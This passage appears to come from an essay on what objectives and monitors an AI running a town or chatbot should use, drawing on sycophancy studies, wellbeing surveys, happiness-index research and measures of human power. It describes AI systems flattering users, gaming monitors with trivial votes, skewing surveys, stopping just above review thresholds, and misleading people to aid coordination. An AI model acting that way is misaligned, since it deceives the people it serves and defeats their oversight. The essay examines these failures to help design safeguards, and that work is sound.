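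Developers usually don't train a chatbot directly on these ratings. They often train a second system, called a preference model, to predict which replies people prefer, and then use its scores to train the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies would discourage disempowering ones. They wrote 3,600 test conversations with Claude's help and kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then produced 32 replies for each.

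The researchers then selected the reply with the highest preference score from larger and larger sets, up to all 32. Choosing from a larger set optimises harder for the preference model's score. The share of disempowering replies did not change substantially. On this test, the preference model did not favour disempowering replies the way users' ratings seemed to, but it gave the chatbot little incentive to protect people's judgement.

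As in the mathematical case where happiness and agency have separate budgets, the outcome then depends on what the system does by default. However, the test's prompts were artificial, and the grading model sometimes judged identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". Picking the best of 32 replies is also much weaker optimisation than full training, which could find ways of scoring highly with the preference model that none of the 32 contained.

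Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential increased over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of new Claude models, but the increase continued over several months, and the people giving ratings may have changed. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations are risky and another 300 are complaints about basic errors. If better models eliminate those errors and the complaints disappear, the risky share rises from 5 to 7.1 per cent even though the number of risky conversations stays the same.

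### Six months of Claude users' wellbeing

Single conversations can't show how people's lives change. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September. It asked them to rate their life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships, and compared their answers with how they used Claude.

Average capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, according to Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the results. The other three measures, including life satisfaction, did not change significantly. Among people aged 18 to 24, capability fell by 0.27, three times the overall drop.

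Life satisfaction holding steady while a second measure gets worse would support the worry about the town. This is a weak example of that pattern, because Anthropic had no comparison group of people who didn't use Claude, and many young people start school or a new job in September, which could make anyone feel less capable. Changes in how much people used Claude did not explain the decline. The largest fall, 0.12, was in people's agreement that they were continually gaining knowledge and skills. Anthropic suggests that people may have felt their progress slowing, which is different from becoming less able.

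Chance is another possibility, since researchers who test four independent measures at the usual 5 per cent level have nearly a one in five chance of at least one false alarm. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* that only 28 per cent of the original group answered the second survey. People whose experience had gone badly may have been less likely to reply. Faisal also quotes Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher who criticised Anthropic for writing its own questions when validated ones were available.

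The result for life satisfaction is also imprecise. If people's two answers correlated at 0.6, as in the earlier calculation for the town, a survey of 624 people could reliably detect only changes of about 0.1 standard deviations or more, which is roughly 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. A smaller decline could easily have gone unnoticed.

Anthropic's interviews about skills suggest that people could become less able without their capability scores showing it. Of the 535 participants, 80 per cent said they had improved or gained at least one skill, while 15 per cent said a skill had deteriorated. The declining skills included coding, writing, close reading, memory and independent thinking. A quarter of the 18-to-24-year-olds reported such a loss, compared with 7 per cent of people aged 45 and over.

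People who had lost a skill, or handed one over to AI, did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than other people rated theirs. Anthropic suggests that they may count what the AI can do as part of what they can do. A programmer who has forgotten how to write code line by line can still finish the job with Claude, so she may rate herself as capable as before. Her answer would then be an example of absorption, because she would be including Claude's help in what she says she can do.

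She isn't necessarily wrong, since people who wear glasses don't call themselves blind. But the difference matters if she loses access to Claude or can't tell when it has made a mistake. Huxiu reports that 69 per cent of the new skills people described involved dependence on AI, compared with 39 per cent of the improvements to skills they already had. Anthropic didn't test people with the assistant switched off, which would have shown how much they could still do alone.

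Losses that people mind seem easier to detect. Users who felt that AI extended their abilities had slightly higher wellbeing, while those who accepted it reluctantly tended to have lower wellbeing. One reluctant user missed writing code by hand but saw no way to return to it. The gap could also arise if unhappy people were more likely to feel resigned about everything, including AI.

In spring, 8 per cent of women's conversations contained clearly sycophantic replies, compared with 2.6 per cent of men's. By September, the figures had fallen to 1 and 0.5 per cent, which Anthropic attributes partly to its efforts to make Claude less sycophantic. Users' life satisfaction did not change significantly over those months, so the company could not have used it to judge whether those efforts had worked.

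### Correlation among people who chose to use AI

How much people used Claude's chat service was almost unrelated to any of the four wellbeing measures. People who used AI deliberately, rather than out of habit, scored higher on all four. Deliberate use had a correlation of 0.36 with self-knowledge but only 0.17 with life satisfaction, where it accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation. Faisal also mentions a Harvard-led study in which daily AI users were 30 per cent more likely to have moderate depression.

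Both findings could be right, since the Anthropic survey included only Claude users. Neither shows how AI affects people. Depression may lead someone to use a chatbot every day, and someone who is clear about what she wants may find it easier to use AI deliberately. A correlation near zero is just as hard to interpret. If lonely people use Claude more and it helps them, the benefit and their initial unhappiness could cancel out.

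The survey also found no significant change in how people rated their relationships, although 7 per cent of those interviewed on the subject had begun asking AI for help instead of asking other people. This is consistent with the trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which people randomly assigned to go without AI assistants became slightly less lonely. People who keep using AI from March to September might be no lonelier at the end than at the start, but still lonelier than they would have been without it.

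Some conclusions don't need random assignment. For example, a man's report that he sent Claude's message and instantly regretted it shows that this can happen. Counting such reports gives a rough idea of how often people make them, but not of how many of these people would have taken equally bad advice from a friend or another source.

### From approval to life satisfaction

The town's objective would detect some harms that approval ratings miss. If a woman gives a thumbs-up to a chatbot's message that later ends her relationship, the chatbot's score goes up. In the town, her monthly life-satisfaction rating would probably fall, and an AI that learned which of its actions preceded such falls would have a reason to stop writing those messages. The failures of engagement and approval as objectives don't show that life satisfaction would fail in the same way.

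These systems were also far from the highest score they could reach. OpenAI's update was one step in training a product that people could stop using, and the company reversed it within days. Harder optimisation for approval would probably produce more skilful flattery, but nobody can predict from these cases how an AI would behave after raising life satisfaction from 7.4 to 9.3.

The users who adopted false beliefs and stayed pleased with the conversation most closely resemble the town's residents. A longer-term measure might detect the damage to these users, because some of them lost money or friends after acting on what Claude had confirmed. But the town's parents have children in good schools, and nothing in their daily lives gives them a reason to lower their ratings.

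## What an AI objective should monitor

The town could count how many decisions residents still make instead of waiting for parents to lower their ratings. It could add this count to the AI's objective or only monitor it. Adding it would give the AI a reason to leave decisions with residents, but also a reason to inflate the count with trivial ones, such as votes on the colour of the bus seats. If the town only monitors the count, the AI has no reason to inflate it or to leave residents any decisions, so the town would accurately record the loss of those decisions without preventing it.

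A monitor is a measurement that people watch without telling the AI to maximise it. It is useful only if a fall in the reading triggers a response. But if a low reading stops the AI from taking over more services, and the AI can predict this, then keeping the reading up helps it raise its score, and the monitor in effect becomes part of the objective. The monitor still works if the only practical way to keep the reading up is to protect what it represents.

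### What happens to an official happiness target

Economists had this argument about governments first. Frey and Stutzer (2008), in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*, argue that a government that tries to maximise a happiness index will manipulate it. Their main precedent is the unemployment figure. *The Use of Happiness Research for Public Policy* (Frey and Stutzer, 2011) describes how British governments in the 1980s tied the headline figure to the number of people claiming benefits, so every rule that made benefits harder to claim also lowered official unemployment. All but one of the many rule changes lowered the figure.

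A happiness index gives officials even more room to change the result. They can change how much each part counts, leave out prisoners or the mentally ill, and choose how to treat people who don't answer. Suppose 1,000 of the town's residents average 4 and the other 19,000 average 9.3. The overall average is 9.04, and dropping the unhappy 1,000 would raise it to 9.3 without improving anyone's life. An AI that controlled the survey would have as much reason to do this as a minister facing an election.

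Residents could also distort the figures. If unhappy districts get more money, people gain by reporting that they are unhappy. Frey and Gallus (2013) conclude in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy* that once a national happiness index becomes a policy goal, nobody can trust it to reflect people's true happiness.

There is some evidence that people answer more honestly than this suggests. *Incentives in surveys* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic, 2022) reports a large survey experiment in which payments designed to reward truthful answers made no difference to how people answered ordinary questions about health and wellbeing. The payments mattered only when the researchers had already filled in a default answer, which biased the responses. However, the participants' answers did not affect services they relied on, such as a local bus. The result also suggests that filling in a high score in advance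 would be an easy way to corrupt the town's survey, because busy residents might leave it unchanged.

*A Happy Choice* (Frijters, Clark and colleagues, 2019) defends wellbeing as the goal of government. It stresses that wellbeing should be measured by citizens' own evaluations of their lives, which respects them as political agents. A government that rejects this goal will still have to aim at something else, and officials manipulate economic figures too. Frey and Stutzer accept that their argument is no reason to maximise national income instead.

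They suggest having an independent body collect the data, much as independent central banks set interest rates, and keeping the surveys separate from particular policy decisions. They don't claim that this would remove the problem. They conclude that a happiness index is useful as a monitor even if nobody maximises it, because voters can use it to judge their government.

Their research on Switzerland also gives some support to satisfaction scores. People in cantons with more rights to propose and vote on laws report higher life satisfaction, even after Frey and Stutzer adjust for many other influences. Better policies could explain that, but a comparison with foreign residents, who live under the same policies but can't vote, suggests that citizens also value taking part for its own sake. Cantons differ in other ways, and Swiss voters, unlike the town's residents, haven't spent six years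 losing interest in voting. Still, if the town abolished its elections tomorrow, its satisfaction score would probably reflect part of the loss.

### Indices that combine several goods

A broader index would omit less. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose measuring physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing, using surveys and records of behaviour. They calculate a Return on Flourishing, which compares the improvement a system causes with the resources it uses, the risks it creates and the alternatives people give up. They measure the improvement against what would have happened without the system, so a town whose scores were already rising couldn't credit the whole rise to its AI.

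Ruan and colleagues want safeguards against gains in one dimension of their index hiding losses in another. Suppose a town scores 80 out of 100 on all six dimensions, and an AI raises five of them to 90 while relationships fall to 50. The average rises from 80 to about 83, but a rule that no dimension may fall below 60 would reject the change. Agency is not one of the six dimensions, although their wider description of flourishing mentions it. They say that nobody has yet calibrated the weights and that the index isn't ready to serve as an AI's reward.

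Multiplying the parts of an index is another way to stop one good from replacing another. *The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) introduces an index of the same name that multiplies agency, wellbeing and economic stability, so the index is zero if any part is zero. Each of the three depends on how much work machines do, how much income the government redistributes and how many people have jobs.

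The product gives much weaker protection against partial losses. If agency falls from 0.8 to 0.6 while wellbeing rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the product of the two stays at 0.48. In Kandasamy's simulations, software agents that learned by trial and error found a combination of heavy automation and little redistribution that scored well through high wellbeing but defeated the metric's purpose. Kandasamy concludes that redistribution needs a separately enforced minimum, so even an index built to balance several goods needed a constraint outside it.

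With both indices, someone must decide how much each good counts. In 2014 Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and colleagues proposed asking the public. They had about 4,600 Americans choose between pairs of hypothetical changes to their lives, such as slightly more of one good or of another, and worked out the weights from their choices. Happiness and life satisfaction had high weights, but so did goods related to family, health, security, values and freedom.

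The town would calculate such an index by multiplying the change in each rating by its weight and adding the results. For example, if control over one's life counted 0.8 times as much as satisfaction, a parent whose satisfaction rose by 1 point while her control fell by 2 would be 0.6 points worse off. The weights reflect people's current preferences, so a parent who has stopped caring about control would give it little weight. The town could keep using weights collected before the system started, but those would miss any genuine change of mind.

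### Counting what people could do

Both problems arise because the index depends on how people feel or what they currently want. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, instead count the goals a person could reach if she tried. Leaving out delays, their formula is

power = log₂ (sum of *C*²),

where *C* is the chance that she would reach a given goal and the sum covers every goal she might have. They square the chances so that a reliable option counts for more than a gamble. The table applies the formula to a mother in a town with four schools.

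| What the mother can do | Sum of *C*² | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Get any of the four for certain | 4 | 2 bits |
| Get the system's choice for certain, or another with a 50% chance on appeal | 1.75 | 0.81 bits |
| Get the system's choice for certain, or another with a 10% chance on appeal | 1.03 | 0.04 bits |
| Get only the system's choice | 1 | 0 bits |

If she likes the school the system picked, she might rate her life a 9 in all four situations. Her power still falls from 2 bits to 0, whether or not she has stopped wanting a choice. Of the measures considered so far, only power would detect an adaptive preference without asking her anything.

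In a test on a small grid, a simulated robot trained to increase a person's power learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the way. It did this in all five training runs without being given the person's destination. But a town is far more complex than a grid with one person and one door. Mitelut and colleagues, who also want agency to be a goal separate from reward, concede that nobody could compute agency for everyone.

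The measure also depends on which goals go into the sum. A free choice among 32 colours of rubbish bin would count for 5 bits, more than twice as much as the choice of school, so an AI that maximised power might offer residents more colours. It wouldn't add them endlessly, because the measure allows for people making more mistakes when they have more options. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) suggests that an AI could also give more weight to goals people are likely to have. This would make bin colours count for less, but a mother who no longer wanted to choose schools would then lose much of the protection the measure gave her.

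This measure of power can also miss a loss of skills. It includes whatever a person can get with the AI's help, so someone who couldn't manage for a day without the system might still score highly. Heitzig and Potham propose having the AI plan as though it might at any time start acting at random or even against people's interests, which would give it a reason to keep them able to cope without it.

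Adding up power across people requires a decision about fairness. The 2025 version sets its inequality parameter at 1. At that setting, no gain to one other person who already has at least two options can justify removing someone's last choice between two options, but gains to two people can if each goes from two options to more than four. Under the 2026 formula, the parameter would have to be about 14.3 to protect one resident's last choice against gains to all the other 19,999, if each of them also had two options.

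Heitzig and Potham expect an AI that maximises human power to behave in some ways that few people would want. It might mislead people about one another's intentions if false beliefs helped them coordinate. It would usually let people pause it but not destroy it, because destroying it would permanently reduce what they could do. Heitzig and Potham also consider an AI that pursues some other aim but must not let people's power fall below its starting level. This would suit the town better, although they warn that sometimes no available plan may meet the condition.

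### Tests of the AI's own behaviour

Some monitors measure how an AI affects people's opportunities instead of what has happened to the people. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues scored ten models on 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks. Each metric describes a behaviour that helps or harms users, such as guiding a student towards her own solution. A language model graded 48,540 simulated conversations, six for each combination of metric and model.

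On average, the models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7 per cent of evaluations and avoided the undesirable ones in 53.1 per cent. They did worst at supporting learning and skills, where the figures were 45.9 and 16.3 per cent. Privacy, creativity and emotional support were common strengths. A user could therefore have a pleasant, private conversation with an assistant that did little to help her learn to manage without it.

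The human experts' majority view matched the automated grader in 83.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. That is good enough to take the low scores for learning seriously, but not to rely on small differences between models, especially as the rankings changed with the weights and the users' ages. The benchmark measures how models behave in simulated conversations, so it cannot show whether anyone lost a skill. Someone who asks for a finished spreadsheet also may not want to learn how to make one.

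AI companies have started to name these goods among their aims. OpenAI's "An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI" (October 2026) makes human agency one of five values that guide its models. Anthropic's "Claude's new constitution" (January 2026) directs its models to generally put safety first when aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI.

Kandasamy surveyed 32 governance frameworks, including several from AI companies, and found that all of them invoked human oversight or something like it, but none gave auditors a number to check. Oversight of AI is also narrower than agency. The town's system accepts every correction, so it would pass a test of whether people can overrule it, even though the council no longer tries to correct it.

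### Limits on how hard the system optimises

The town could also limit how far the system optimises, because most of the loss in the earlier table of stopping points came in the last few per cent before the maximum. Neth considers a plan he calls "chill optimization", in which people let a system maximise the best proxy they have, stop it when life starts getting worse, build a better proxy and begin again. They need to know only whether things are improving overall, without having to measure everything they value.

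Neth doubts that they would know even that. Some damage appears long after the decision that caused it. If life gets worse, the cause could be a flood or a hostile neighbour while the system is still helping, and stopping it would then add to the harm. An institution may also have legal reasons to keep using a proxy that everybody knows is failing.

The town could instead keep changing the proxy. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, people repeatedly identify where extra resources would add the most value and where they add the least, then have the system move resources from the second place to the first while everything else stays fixed. Under their assumptions, this eventually reaches the best possible state. Neth points out that this requires people to measure each feature and its contribution to true value, and to hold constant things that nobody measures. Using several proxies at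 once helps, but all of them might omit the same thing.

A quantilizer, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits the risk of harm without anyone having to detect a decline. It starts with a range of ordinary plans, such as those a human council might adopt, ranks them by expected score and picks at random from the top portion. Suppose one ordinary plan in 1,000 would permanently take some important decision away from residents, and the system picks from the best tenth. Even if every such plan were in that tenth, the system would have only a one in 100 chance of picking one. A system that always chose the highest-scoring plan might pick a harmful one every time.

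The risk still builds up, and at one chance in 100 a month, the town would have a slightly better than even chance of at least one such loss within six years. The protection also depends on the ordinary plans being fairly safe, and the town gives up any extra benefit the best plan would have brought.

Heitzig and Potham limit optimisation in a similar way because they expect their measure to miss some aspects of power. Their robot is more likely to choose actions that give people more power, but it doesn't always choose the best one. In the 2026 version, setting the robot's parameter to 1 makes it twice as likely to choose an action as an alternative that scores one bit lower, and setting it to 3 makes it eight times as likely. A low setting makes the robot less likely to exploit a flaw in the measure, but more likely to take actions that the measure correctly identifies as harmful.

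### Monitors for lost agency, anomie and boredom

No single measure would cover all three harms, so the table pairs records of what people do, which scale norming doesn't affect, with questions, which can pick up losses that leave no record. It also gives a likely way for each measure to fail.

| Harm | Metric that misses it | Behavioural monitor | How it could fail | Question for residents | How it could fail |
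|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost agency | Life satisfaction, once people stop wanting the choice | Share of listed decisions that residents make | The system leaves them only minor ones | "If you wanted this decision changed, could you get it changed?" | People feel in control when they aren't |
| Anomie | Income, or average satisfaction if few people suffer | Membership of clubs, unions and congregations | People stay on the books but stop attending | "How much would be enough for you, and would your neighbours agree?" | People give the answer they think is respectable |
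| Boredom | Affect, if entertainment dulls the feeling | Activities that people take up and still do a year later | The system steers people into easy hobbies | "What did you do last week that you would choose to do again?" | People who expect little are easily pleased |

Comparing what residents feel with what the records show is most useful when the two disagree. If residents feel that they could change decisions but no appeal has succeeded for three years, someone should find out why. The town could also test residents' skills by switching the system off for one planned day a year and recording which services they managed to run. This would show a loss of skill years before a real failure did. The system would have a reason to game the test by preparing residents for a date it knew in advance, but that would be welcome if it taught them to run the clinics for a day.

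### A threshold for the town

Suppose that before the system starts, the council lists 100 kinds of decision that matter to residents, such as how to place children in schools and which roads to repair first. A decision counts as the residents' own only if they or their councillors chose between at least two real options and the system carried out their choice. Pressing "approve" doesn't count. An independent office counts these decisions, and a total below 60 triggers a review. All the numbers in this table are invented except the first and last satisfaction scores, which come from the original example.

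| Years after the first survey | Average life satisfaction | Decisions residents make, out of 100 | How much influence residents feel they have (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.4 | 84 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 80 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 74 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 8.7 | 66 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 58 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 9.1 | 45 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 9.3 | 31 | 6.5 |

Satisfaction rises every year, and residents feel slightly more influential at the end than at the beginning. Only the tally of decisions shows that they are making fewer of them. The tally crosses the threshold in the fourth year, when residents still make more than half the decisions on the list and many remember how to make them.

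During the review, the system keeps running the buses but can't take over anything more. The independent office tells residents which decisions they have lost, then returns some of those decisions for a year in a randomly chosen half of the town's districts. It returns them to whole districts because a parent who opted out alone would be at a disadvantage.

If satisfaction falls by 0.2 points in those districts and most people there still vote to keep the decisions, the objective was missing something they value. If they hand the decisions back after a year of using them, the losses mattered less than the council feared, and it can lower the threshold. Detecting a 0.2-point difference would take about 1,600 people in each group if answers vary as much as they did in Fabian's survey. The groups would need to be somewhat larger because neighbours tend to give similar answers.

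An AI that could predict the review would try to avoid it. It might hold 50 new votes on trivial matters, which would raise the residents' share from 58 out of 100 decisions to 108 out of 150, or 72 per cent. Fixing the list of decisions in advance prevents this. The AI could also take the 40 most important decisions and leave the other 60 to residents. Residents could prevent that by ranking the decisions by importance at the start, so that losing control of school placements counts for more than losing control of the flower beds.

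Even an honest AI would tend to stop just above the threshold. In the earlier example where happiness and agency compete for resources, a town that began with 3 units of each gains nothing if the minimum for agency is 2, but its total rises from 6 to 6.34 if the minimum is 2.5. The council should therefore set the threshold at a level it would be content to live with, rather than one it would consider an emergency.

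### Whose idea of a good life

A resident who hates meetings could object that the council has imposed its own values by counting decisions. Other people would choose to monitor other things. Frey and Stutzer point out that some people want above all to live in a way that pleases God, while others want freedom or self-esteem. A count of council decisions suits the second group better than the first.

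Leaving out the monitors wouldn't make the system neutral, because the town made a judgement about what a good life is when it chose its objective. Frey and Stutzer argue that any measure of happiness contains such a judgement. Life satisfaction suits people who judge their lives by looking back on them, and affect suits those who care about how each day feels.

Monitoring participation also imposes less on people than maximising it does. An AI that maximised participation would have a reason to keep the resident in meetings every evening, whereas one that monitored it would require nothing of her unless the tally fell below the threshold. Even then, she could vote to leave the decisions with the system. Anderson and colleagues want similar protections in a chatbot designed for long-term wellbeing. It would state its objectives and justify any disagreement with the user, who could always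 overrule it.

Frey and Stutzer think people should agree on such rules before they know how the rules will affect them. For the town, that means choosing the monitors before the system starts, when nobody knows whose decisions it will take over and it hasn't yet influenced what anyone wants. In a later paper, Stutzer argues that wellbeing research should inform democratic debate, which would leave the choice of monitors to residents rather than experts or the AI.

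The residents who made that choice would bind later residents. Renewing the list every ten years would give the granddaughter born under the system a say, but by then the system may have shaped what she thinks is worth counting.
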